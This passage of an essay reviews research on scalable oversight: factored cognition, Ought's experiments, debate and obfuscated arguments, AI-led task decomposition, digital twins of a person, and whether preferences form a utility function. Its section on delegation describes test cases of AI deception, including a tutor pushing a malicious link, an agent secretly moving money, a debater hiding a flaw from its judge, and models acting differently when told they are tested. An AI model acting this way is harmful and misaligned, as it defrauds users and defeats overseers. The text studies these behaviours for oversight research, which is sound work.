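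If one Edith had both watched the recordings and thought about the dog, she might have concluded the opposite. After seeing the creature shield a burn for days, she might have decided that looking for help was never the real reason. The question was hard because facts about the creature could change her standard for what counts. Reflective equilibrium depends on adjusting the facts and the standard to each other, but the two were handled in separate branches of the tree.

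The Edith at the top of the tree can repair this by asking whether an animal that shields its burns but does not turn to anyone for help changes her view of what makes suffering count. But she can only ask this if she knows about the shielding, and the report's writer left it out because nobody had told them it might matter.

### The case for splitting

Modern economies build things as complicated as cars by dividing the work. A commenter on the relay experiment pointed out that short tasks also produce more training data, because researchers can collect many examples of what people do in ten minutes and very few of what they do in ten years. The commenter also thought that competition made the assumption important, because if split-up work is much less capable than other methods, developers will have strong incentives to use the others, whether or not these produce aligned systems.

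Splitting can also make checking more reliable. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who has to decide whether to accept an argument that only an AI could have produced. Suppose each small check exposes a false claim at least half of the time, whatever the AI replies. If the person makes no mistakes, a false claim has at most a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five checks. But more checks also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

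Splitting one large check into several small ones may make it more reliable for the same effort. In a worked example about multiplying matrices, five small checks met the paper's targets for both kinds of error, while repeating the whole calculation did not. No people took part, so the difficulty of each check was assumed. The theory also requires that each check have a known chance of exposing a flaw. It covers only statements that are either true or false, such as "this schedule has no clashes", which may exclude value judgements such as "this creature's suffering counts".

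People can even help to evaluate an AI without anyone judging a whole question. In Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama's *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), a randomly chosen specialist says only whether the answer lies in their own field. A cardiologist might rule out heart disease without knowing the right diagnosis. If there are K options, and the AI avoids the ruled-out option on a share r of such questions, its accuracy is estimated by:

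accuracy = (K − 1) × r − (K − 2)

With four options and r = 0.9, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent. The formula works only if the list of options is complete and exactly one of them is right. Edith's doctor could rule out one living arrangement on medical grounds, but two of the others might both be acceptable. The method also measures the AI's accuracy across many questions, so Edith could not use it to decide which option to choose.

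### What a short session leaves out

Some knowledge may never get written down in the notes. Rafael Núñez, a cognitive scientist who studies how people do mathematics, says in Scientific American's *Project Polymath* that mathematicians at a blackboard also communicate through voice and body language. A tree whose members pass each other only text would lose this. But the members are all copies of Edith, so they already share everything she knew when the session began, including what she could never put into words. They cannot share what one copy picks up during her session but can't put into words, such as the unease she feels after watching the creature for an hour.

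Other problems seem to need long immersion. Someone might solve a mathematical puzzle in five hours but make no progress in the first ten minutes. Thirty people with ten minutes each also have five hours in total, but each has to start by understanding the puzzle. The mathematician Terence Tao made a related point, also in Scientific American. He thought online collaboration might suit famous conjectures less well than some other hard problems, because experts already know all the approaches that fail.

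Defenders of factored cognition correctly reply that a person who thinks for years also works in small steps, attending to one thing at a time and relying on memory and notes. But her memory holds far more than she could write down, and each step can change how she sees the next. In a tree, the questions and replies have to contain all of that.

Ought tested this with people. According to Owain Evans, one of its researchers, such experiments involved no machine learning and were meant to show whether amplification and debate were viable. In the relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018, each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes before handing it to someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

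One player described opening ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. Players made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step. In one problem about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a player could do without understanding the rest of the problem. Finding a bug was harder to hand over because it often required understanding both the problem and the code. On at least one problem, players decided that some of them should only tidy the notes, which may have helped later players but used up sessions.

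One of the people behind the experiment thought the results showed little about factored cognition in general, because the difficulty might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The experiment also tested a chain under harsher conditions than QACI's, using strangers instead of copies of one person and giving them minutes instead of a day. It is therefore weak evidence against QACI and doesn't directly test a tree.

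### Flaws that no single step shows

Ought's next experiment, described in Ought (2020), did use trees. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely to be true or very likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

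The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations, and at depth 2, they also saw the smaller claims between the claim and the quotations.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

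These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the team chose the passing mark for each depth after seeing the results. Two other reasonable settings at depth 2 gave accuracies of 59 and 55 per cent, and rejecting every claim would have given 51 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought concluded that the method could identify some bad arguments but was brittle, and that the data did not show whether depth 2 was better than depth 1.

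The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which suggests teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence against the claim was scattered through the review, in details such as one character having finished college. No short quotation could correct the first impression, but anyone who read the whole review would have realised the characters were adults.

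Another argument concerned a film banned in China. Its smaller claims established that the film had political content and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread, but the reviewer cared about its artistic treatment of history. The smaller claims looked convincing together, and the judges didn't notice that the main claim did not follow from them. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and no sentence in the review described the problem.

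True claims could fail for a similar reason. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs on scenes that make a film experimental without using the word "experimental", and a few short quotations would not convey the effect. Ought expected larger trees and written rebuttals to help with such cases but had not tested either.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's condition explains why more checking may not be enough. If a flaw is visible only when someone reads two steps together, and every check covers only one step, the chance of exposing it is zero however many checks are run. The designers would need checks that compare steps, and would need to know which comparisons matter.

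### Obfuscated arguments

A flaw can also lie in a single step that nobody can find. This problem arose in work on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. In a recursive debate, one system splits its argument into smaller claims and the other challenges one of them. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the person to judge. If the conclusion is false, an honest opponent should be able to trace the error to such a claim.

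An obfuscated argument is so large that an opponent can know its conclusion is false but not where the error is. Suppose it has 100 smaller claims, and each looks 99 per cent likely to be true. An opponent who has to pick one to challenge will probably pick a true one and lose. The dishonest system making the argument may not know where the error is either, in which case questioning it would not help.

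Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that doesn't require the opponent to find the error. A prover splits the argument into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover then has to pick a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99 per cent. If the claims are independent, the whole argument then has a 37 per cent chance of holding (0.99^100), so the prover has not established its conclusion. A prover that doesn't know where the error is will find it hard to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

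They prove that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion much. The 100-claim argument is unstable, because raising each claim's probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent would raise the probability that all of them are true from 37 to 90 per cent. An argument with several separate lines of support is more likely to be stable. The guarantee does not cover a true conclusion supported only by unstable arguments. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, accordingly describe the result as being about the conditions under which recursive debate stays sound.

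The theorem would not settle the case of the creature. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc note that an earlier analysis of debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues treats the person's judgements as defining what is correct. Edith's reply about her dog would count as correct under that rule. She answered the question honestly, and the tree went wrong because of what the question left out.

### When a model does the splitting

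Wu and colleagues ran an early test of breaking a task into parts in 2021, when they had GPT-3 summarise novels section by section. Errors built up, even though books are easy to divide. GPT-3 could not read a whole novel at once. Current models can, so the main remaining reason to split a book is that the people who check the summary have limited time. A value question has no ready-made divisions, so somebody has to decide what its parts are.

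Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave this job to GPT-5-mini. The model split each question into about nine parts, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the parts where its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could correct the others. The model then combined everything into a final answer. The main comparison used 122 questions on which the model had been unusually unsure. The accuracy of the majority answers was:

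| Task | People alone | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual searches (FACTS Search) | 45% | 55% |
| Questions about long stories (QuALITY) | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Specialist questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0% | 18% |
| Reasoning puzzles (Big-Bench) | 28% | 26% |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 50% | 8% |
| AI tutor with a secret aim (Hidden Agenda) | 57% | 0% |
| AI agent with a secret task (SHADE-Arena) | 17% | 0% |
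| AI that defends false answers (Web of Lies) | 100% | 0% |

The method suited factual searches because each fact could be looked up separately. The gain on long stories is harder to attribute to people, since the model answered more than 99 per cent of those parts itself. The science questions required several constraints to be met together, and the model sometimes answered every part confidently but wrongly. For some logic puzzles, it translated each statement into symbols but never listed solving the puzzle as a part.

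The deception results show most clearly how breaking a question into parts can leave out the original question. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click on a malicious link. People had to say whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, but GPT-5-mini produced ten parts about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another case, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model wrote 14 parts about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all of them itself with high confidence. Someone could answer every part correctly without considering whether the AI was trustworthy.

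*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) cites this study for finding that delegation helped with factual and reading tasks but failed completely at detecting deception. The citation is accurate, but the evidence for the finding is limited. Each deception set contributed at most ten conversations, all chosen because the model was unsure about them. The 18 per cent accuracy on specialist questions came from two correct answers. Across all 122 questions, individual participants were right about 26 per cent of the time with delegation and 28 per cent without, so there was no overall gain. The introduction to Xu and colleagues' paper gives the change on deception as "+0pp", which reads as no change, although accuracy fell to zero.

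Shi and colleagues then revised the method. The new version states the overall aim, explains how each part serves it, and lets the person review the final answer. They tested it with Gemini 3 Flash as part of a larger study with 3,957 questions and 416 raters. This time, accuracy at detecting deception did not fall sharply. On SHADE-Arena, three-person panels were about 61 per cent accurate without help and 72 per cent accurate with delegation. On a set of possibly deceptive messages, they were 47 per cent accurate without help and 48 per cent with delegation. Keeping the aim in view may be the reason, but the model, the questions and the final review had changed too.

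Overall accuracy was 62.5 per cent without help and 64.5 per cent with it. But on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, the panels' accuracy was 36.2 per cent without help and 21.8 per cent with it. Different people took part in each condition, and the researchers could not establish that the assignment was random, so delegation may not explain the whole difference. This is still a bad sign for a method meant to let people correct a model. On a set of questions about cultures, the model had already filled in 96 per cent of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

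Splitting a question could also multiply mistakes. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year fitted two clues. Three people each started from a different fact supplied by the model, and each named a different wrong director. One of them had been shown the right name in the first round, but arguments in the second round led them to drop it.

The case closest to a value judgement came from a set in which raters guess which of two AI replies a user preferred. The user was worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. Reply A engaged with this worry and ended with a question, while reply B opened with general reassurance. The user preferred A, and all three raters who worked without help guessed this correctly. With delegation, the model wrote three questions and filled in the answers. It filled in B for which reply gave more empathetic and detailed validation,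 yes for whether the replies shared the same stock text, and B for which was better overall. It made no use of the answer about stock text, and all three raters chose B.

The raters had not seen the user's earlier conversation, so their choice was not necessarily bad reasoning. But the first sub-question presupposed that validation was what mattered, which the raters were supposed to judge for themselves. In amplification, Edith would write the sub-questions herself, so they would at least reflect her own priorities. But they would also reflect her first impression of what the question is about, and her copies would accept that impression when they answered. If she starts by asking whether the creature looks to anyone for help, several careful replies may only make her more confident in a standard she has never examined.

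## How faithfully a person's judgement can be simulated

So far, we have assumed that every copy of Edith thinks exactly as she would. In practice, the copies may only resemble her, and the AI would then pursue their conclusions rather than hers. How likely this is depends on how a scheme defines a simulated human.

### Three kinds of simulated answerer

An exact model of a person's brain has been defined but never built. Christiano's 2012 scheme relies on one, as does the ideal form of HCH, which has a perfect copy of Edith at every point in the tree. QACI goes further by using Edith herself and the world around her, after locating her with a random file. Nobody runs these simulations, so they can't be compared with the person.

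Iterated amplification and Christiano's Arbital recipe use a model trained on one person's answers, while recursive reward modelling uses a model trained on one person's ratings. In the 2021 chain of delegates, the AI has to predict Edith's future circumstances as well as her opinions. Demski's systems learn from many people's feedback and don't imitate anyone in particular.

A general language model told to play a person is by far the easiest simulated answerer to build, though none of these schemes originally called for one. Somebody gives the model a long record of Edith's answers and asks what she would say next. Researchers call this a digital twin, and most of the available measurements are of digital twins. These measurements are weak evidence about a perfect brain model, but they do show how much of a person's judgement a model can recover from a few hours of her answers, and a model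 trained on Edith would start from similar material.

### Predicting recorded answers

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, finances and opinions, which took each person nearly two and a half hours. The researchers held back the answers to 88 questions, gave GPT-4.1-mini the rest, and had it predict the missing ones. A few weeks later, the same people answered those 88 questions again.

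For questions with a numerical scale, the researchers measured accuracy as:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ range of the scale)

If Edith answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83 per cent. The averages were:

| Source of the answers | Match with the person's original answers |
|---|---|
| Random guesses | 59.2% |
| Digital twins | 71.7% |
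| The same people, asked again | 81.7% |

The twins were 88 per cent as accurate as the people themselves, while random guesses were 72 per cent as accurate by the same measure. The twins therefore closed only a little over half the gap between random guessing and a person's own consistency.

New questions are a harder test. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article or apply for a job. Twins built on GPT-4.1 were 74.8 per cent accurate when given each person's full record and 74.6 per cent accurate when given only 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With no information about the person, the model was 73.4 per cent accurate, while random answers were 62.9 per cent accurate. The nearest human benchmark is the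 81.7 per cent from the earlier questions.

The full record helped more with telling people apart. Across participants, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for twins given only demographic facts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose Edith rates her lack of control over her life at 2 out of 7 and her neighbour rates his at 4. Twins that know only their demographics might give both of them a 3. Twins with full records might give 3 and 5, which is the right order, but each score is still one point out. This would be useful to a researcher studying who feels powerless, but not to an AI that has to act on Edith's own score, because her twin's answer is 3 either way.

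The best results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which combined surveys with two-hour interviews that an AI conducted with 1,052 American adults. In the November 2026 version of the paper, simulations that used both sources were 72.8 per cent accurate on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, compared with 60.4 per cent for simulations based only on demographics. People matched their own answers from two weeks earlier 79.5 per cent of the time. A model with further training reached 75.2 per cent, 4.3 points below the human figure.

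However, that model had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. Designers could give a simulated Edith this advantage on common survey questions, but not on questions that nobody has answered. The interviews and surveys also did not improve predictions of what people did in economic games with money at stake.

Newer models do not necessarily make better twins. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated Toubia and colleagues' 17 tasks with six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, and got accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent. Most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce. Peng and colleagues got their best overall results from GPT-4.1, although they also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

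Another way to test a model is to have it pick which of four replies a person really wrote. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 this task. It was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the majority vote of human judges on the same set. The judges were not the writers of the replies, so this comparison makes the model look better than a comparison with the writers would.

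Simulated answers can match a group's averages and still completely fail to represent the individuals in it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average and the spread unchanged, even though each person would then have another person's answers. In their tests, twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment while revealing little about who differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem in predicting people's personality scores from their writing. Many models had low average errors because their predictions stayed close to typical scores.

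### How the copies differ from people

The most persistent error is that twins' answers vary too little. In Peng and colleagues' studies, they varied less than the real people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the answer of the person it simulated, but only 0.175 away from the answer the model gave when it knew nothing about that person. If Edith's twin behaves like this, its answers could depend more on which language model is used than on whom it simulates.

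The twins also erred in particular directions. They were more trusting than the people they represented, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more comfortable with algorithms that make hiring decisions. Toubia and colleagues asked about a vaccine that carries a 5 per cent risk of death but prevents a flu with a 10 per cent risk. About 45 per cent of people refused it, compared with 4 per cent of twins. A simulated Edith with the same tendency might accept a doctor's advice to move into a care home when the real Edith would refuse it.

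Simulated people can also be too consistent. Park and colleagues found that their simulations exaggerated how strongly people's answers to different questions are correlated and how neatly their attitudes follow political lines. Richer information about each person reduced these and other distortions but didn't remove them. In Zhang and Ma's personality tests, twins' answers were often more closely tied to a single trait than people's answers were. The real Edith may insist on her independence and still be glad that her daughter locks the cooker at night. A twin that has learned about her independence may object to the lock because independent people usually would. A process that looks for conflicts among her values would then miss one that she needs to think about, and might settle too early.

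Some of the twins' answers depend on knowledge the person lacks. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, people's estimates moved towards a high or low number they had just seen, whereas 98.8 per cent of the twins gave the correct figure of 54. Models also tend to revise their beliefs more correctly than people do. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that large models given evidence from historical criminal trials roughly followed Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a probability, without being told to.

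Large models could also follow formulas for less rational thinking. One describes a person who changes her mind too little:

new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × belief according to Bayes' rule

Suppose Edith thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her memory is failing, and a test result should raise this to 60 per cent. With χ = 0.5, she would move only halfway, to 40 per cent. A simulator could apply this rule, but somebody would first have to measure χ for Edith, and χ may vary by topic. She may, for example, resist evidence about her memory more than evidence about the weather.

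Extra knowledge in the simulator can make Edith's considered judgement harder to learn. The scheme is meant to learn what she would think if she knew more, so the simulator has to predict how she would respond to new facts. If the model already contains those facts and conclusions drawn from them, it is hard to tell whether a changed answer reflects her judgement or the model's.

A model's answers can also change when it is told that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, told 20 models that they were the leader of a country and asked how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Across 12,800 judgements, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested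 for alignment with human values".

The reasons behind the answers changed too. Without that sentence, the chance of success was the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims were the largest influence on 12, mainly because the chance of success mattered less. The weight on civilian victims did not reliably increase. No people took the test, so we don't know how strongly humans would react, and the models were playing an unnamed leader instead of a real individual. Still, a simulated Edith who reads "what should the utility function be?" has good reason to suspect a test, and her answers may reflect what the model has learned to say about human values in general.

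### A simulated version of a real deliberation

Tests of single answers cannot show whether a simulated person changes her mind as the real one would. A South Korean citizens' panel provides a rare comparison. In 2017, its members considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They answered a survey before receiving any information, again after studying the arguments, and once more after three days of discussion.

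Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, recreated this process with six language models. For each model, they built 498 agents from the records of real respondents to the first survey, matching the panel's initial mix of opinions, sexes and ages. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side, was:

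| | At the start | After the information | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna agents | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash agents | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

Support at the start ranged from 29 to 89 per cent across the six models. By the end, all six had a majority for halting construction, although every model correctly named the real outcome when asked directly. After the information stage, support in the two models in the table was close to the panel's, but only because theirs was falling while the panel's was rising. Anyone who tested them only at that stage would have judged them accurate.

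The researchers also ran the discussion with each agent able to read only its own earlier contributions. The final shares were within nine points of those from the debates, so most of the movement that had looked like agents persuading one another also happened when they had no contact.

In another experiment, the researchers showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label. Fewer agents changed sides when the argument was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label. When it was labelled as the agent's own previous contribution, between 81 and 93 per cent changed sides. In QACI, every note comes from an earlier Edith, and in HCH every reply comes from a copy of her. A simulator with this weakness would accept almost any mistake an earlier session had made, even if the real Edith would recognise it.

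The comparison has limits. Each agent was given only its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The real session also included expert presentations and questions, and the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. More detailed twins might do better, but the most detailed twins described above have not been tested in a comparable way.

### Small errors over many rounds

A simulator can be very accurate on recorded questions and still go badly wrong when it reads its own output. Suppose a simulator of Edith is slightly too ordinary, and moves every answer 5 per cent of the way towards the average person's. Edith scores staying at home at 0.9 and would keep to that score however often she reconsidered it. The average person would give it 0.5. In each round, the simulator reads its last score and produces a new one, so after n rounds the score is:

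0.5 + 0.4 × 0.95ⁿ

| Rounds | Simulated score for staying at home |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 14 | 0.695 |
| 20 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.53 |

If the care home scores 0.7, the AI would move her there from round 14 onwards. A test on recorded answers would reveal only the 0.02 error in the first row. By Toubia and colleagues' measure, the simulator would be 98 per cent accurate, far better than any existing twin and better than most people are at matching their own earlier answers. If the designers simulated someone who hates living at home and scores it at 0.1, the process would end up close to 0.5 for that person too.

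Jang and colleagues observed something similar when agents debated Korean environmental and family policy. On six of seven questions, groups whose members all began on one side finished close to groups whose members all began on the other. On five of the seven, the real population's view lay outside the range of the groups' final views. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) cites a study of long-term digital activity in which simulated people converged on a positively skewed "average person". Du and colleagues report that models in an earlier test, BehaviorChain, also became worse at predicting a person's next action as the chain of actions grew longer.

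Asking the simulator whether it is still in character may not reveal the change. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms and ran 1,370 conversations of 18 turns each. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' descriptions of their own symptoms hardly changed. But when separate models rated the conversations, the scores for the strongest personas fell by 3.5 points on a 36-point scale. The drop was 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A simulated Edith could therefore go on describing herself as fiercely independent while her decisions became less independent. However, the study used invented personas, and 18 turns is very short compared with the chains in the proposed schemes.

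*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi et al., 2026) ran 25 agents for up to 300 steps in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent acted with a description of its values and moral limits in view, and could rewrite that description after reflecting on its memories. Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral limits, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent with a ruthless personality added, "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power."

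The model's training and the prompt may explain this apparent moral growth. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training encourages helpful and harmless behaviour, and the prompt asked them to compare their old and new descriptions. The researchers say they cannot separate these influences from the effects of scarcity, and they had no human comparison. In a separate trial, agents that reflected more often also revised their descriptions more often, with five revisions when the threshold for reflection was low and one when it was high. If the same is true of a simulated Edith, a designer's choice of how often she reflects could affect who she becomes.

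Current tests rarely examine how faithfully a person's judgement can be simulated. *THEATRON* (2026) notes that existing evaluations mainly measure imitation or the next step, rather than whether a simulated person makes stable decisions over a long period. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) lists predicting specific people's behaviour on new tasks and persona drift over long histories as future work.

### Answers outside the data

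Drift would be easier to correct if somebody knew what Edith's answer in round 50 should be. But she gave her recorded answers without having read 49 rounds of her own notes, so they can't be used to tell whether a change in the simulated score is an error or the result of good reflection. Park and colleagues could calculate that their best model fell 4.3 points short of human consistency because real people had answered the same questions twice, but nobody has a comparable figure for round 50.

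A simulated judgement that stays the same is no more reassuring than one that changes. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a language model asked to imagine different circumstances often paraphrases its earlier view instead of working out what would follow. Jang and colleagues found that about half of their agents changed sides during a debate, but far fewer did so if the prompt restated their starting position. So a simulated Edith might drift if her notes leave out her last answer and get stuck if they include it. Neither result would show what the real Edith would have concluded.

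Statistical corrections have the same limit. Researchers can measure a simulator's average error against real answers and subtract it. Wang and colleagues warn that applying this correction to people who haven't answered the questions requires extra assumptions about how similar they are to those who have, so they don't treat the corrected results as validated for those people. Applying a correction measured on Edith's first answer to her fiftieth requires a similar assumption, and nobody can collect the later answers to test it.

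A brain model avoids this only if it is exact. In Christiano's 2012 definition, several models might explain the brain recordings almost equally well but behave differently after a thousand years with an unlimited computer. The definition would still pick one, but nobody could check that the chosen model would keep thinking like Edith.

Schemes with short sessions allow a partial check of the simulation. In QACI, each session begins on the same ordinary morning, so designers could give the real Edith the notes from session 49, let her work for a day, and compare her answer with the simulated one. Amplification already includes this kind of check, since the real Edith regularly answers questions with the current model's help. Such checks should expose a simulated Edith who accepts any argument attributed to her.

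The designers would have trouble detecting the small pull towards the average person. If Edith's own scores typically vary by 0.15 from one day to the next, they would need about 225 days of her answers to measure her average score to within about 0.01, half the size of the error they are looking for. She would also remember the earlier days, unlike the simulated Edith. Even a perfect match would show only that the simulator had taken one step correctly from the notes it was given. If the notes had already drifted, the real Edith would be continuing from reasoning that was not hers.

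## Whether human judgement contains a stable utility function

Even if every simulated answer were the one Edith would have given, refining those answers would produce a good utility function only under further conditions. Her preferences must be consistent enough to express as numbers, and the process must distinguish her values from her mistakes. Different ways of thinking things over must lead her to roughly the same conclusions. And because an AI will maximize the resulting utility function as hard as it can, any errors left in it must be harmless.

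### Preferences that go round in a circle

Edith now has another option, her daughter's spare room. When she compares her house with the care home, she thinks about who decides when she eats, and prefers the house. When she compares the care home with the spare room, she thinks about being a burden, and prefers the care home. When she compares the spare room with her house, she thinks about falling, and prefers the spare room.

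Each preference is reasonable, but no utility function can represent all of them, because it would need:

U(house) > U(care home) > U(spare room) > U(house)

The house would have to score higher than itself. Someone could also make money from her by charging £10 for each move to a place she prefers. She would pay to move from her house to the spare room, then to the care home, then back to her house. She would then be £30 poorer and willing to make the same moves again.

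She could break the circle by giving up any one of these preferences. If she stops preferring the spare room to her house, the house ranks first. If she stops preferring her house to the care home, the care home ranks first, and if she stops preferring the care home to the spare room, the spare room does. Telling her to be consistent therefore doesn't help decide where she should live.

Real people contradict themselves in many ways, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys the evidence. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. Their preferences can depend on the order of the questions and on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Time alone can reverse a preference. Edith might plan to start physiotherapy next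 month and then put it off when the day comes, although she has learned nothing new.

More thought could clear up some of this. If Edith sees both descriptions of the treatment side by side, she will realise they describe the same thing, though she will still have to decide which of her reactions to keep. Other effects are harder to undo. People often come to value an option more because they chose it, and Kanwal and Tran report that this happens most when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Those are the preferences refinement is supposed to clarify. An Edith who hesitantly favours her house in an early session may become attached to it because she favoured it, and carry that attachment into later sessions.

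### Goods with no exchange rate

Edith may also have no preference between two options that she doesn't regard as equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a preferential gap. It gives the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country, where they risk severe poverty, and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The options are good and bad in such different ways that it may make no sense to call either better.

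A small improvement shows how a gap differs from a tie. If the house and the care home were exactly tied for Edith, a slightly better view from the care home would make her prefer it. With a gap, she can agree that the view is an improvement and still be unable to choose. A utility function cannot represent this. Since she prefers neither option, it would have to assign them equal utility, and then any improvement to one would make her prefer it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite empirical work in which people had such gaps, and conclude that utility functions can at best approximate human preferences.

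They also argue that human preferences are derived from something more basic, namely reasons and concepts such as honesty, beauty or health. People evaluate the options under each concept, then form a preference by weighing those evaluations against one another where they can. If that is right, asking how many years of life Edith would give up to stay at home may create the exchange rate that the question appears to measure. An answer of "three years" could be a sensible decision, but another careful process might have led her to one year or five.

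An AI could record a range instead of a single number. If the house scores from 5 to 9 and the care home from 6 to 7, the ranges overlap, so the AI leaves the choice to her. That respects the gap in her judgement, but an AI that has to act while she is asleep or confused still needs a rule for overlapping ranges.

### Building a utility function instead of finding one

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, accepts nearly all of this and concludes that designers should construct a utility function for a person, since they cannot expect to discover one. Armstrong's research agenda starts from partial preferences, which compare situations in one respect and hold everything else constant. "I would rather not be a burden" is one. The process would work roughly as follows:

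1. Find the partial preferences in the person's own mental models by asking short hypothetical questions that disturb their thinking as little as possible.
2. Give each one a weight according to how strongly the person holds it.
3. Extend the partial preferences to situations the person has never considered, put them on a common scale and add them up.
4. Use the person's preferences about their own preferences to adjust the weights.

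Edith's circle disappears under this treatment. It arose because each comparison brought a different concern to mind, whereas the sum always includes all of them. With some invented scores from 0 to 1, it might look like this:

| Concern | Weight | House | Care home | Spare room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running her own day | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Not burdening her daughter | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Not falling | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
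| Weighted total | | 6.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 |

The care home ranks first, but Edith also wishes she were less afraid of falling. If this wish halves the weight on falls, the totals become 6.8, 6.0 and 4.6, and staying in her house ranks first instead. So the construction always gives an answer, but the answer depends on how much the designers let one preference influence another.

Armstrong acknowledges that the method involves arbitrary choices, and aims for an adequate result rather than an ideal one. He hopes that any reasonable version would avoid disasters, because the sum includes the preferences by which Edith would recognise one. On this view, a utility function is worth having despite its poor fit to human judgement, because it is more likely than a set of conflicting preferences to stay the same when an AI modifies itself. One reader went further, arguing that there are no "actual preferences"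 for the AI to check its result against, and that the best it can do is model people as they want to be modelled.

Another reader doubted the third step. Many people value happy experiences, but nobody knows how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, so it is unclear how to extend that preference to every possible world. Armstrong agreed that the machine learning of the time could not do this. The agenda also leaves open what to do about people who reject any account of their values because a machine produced it.

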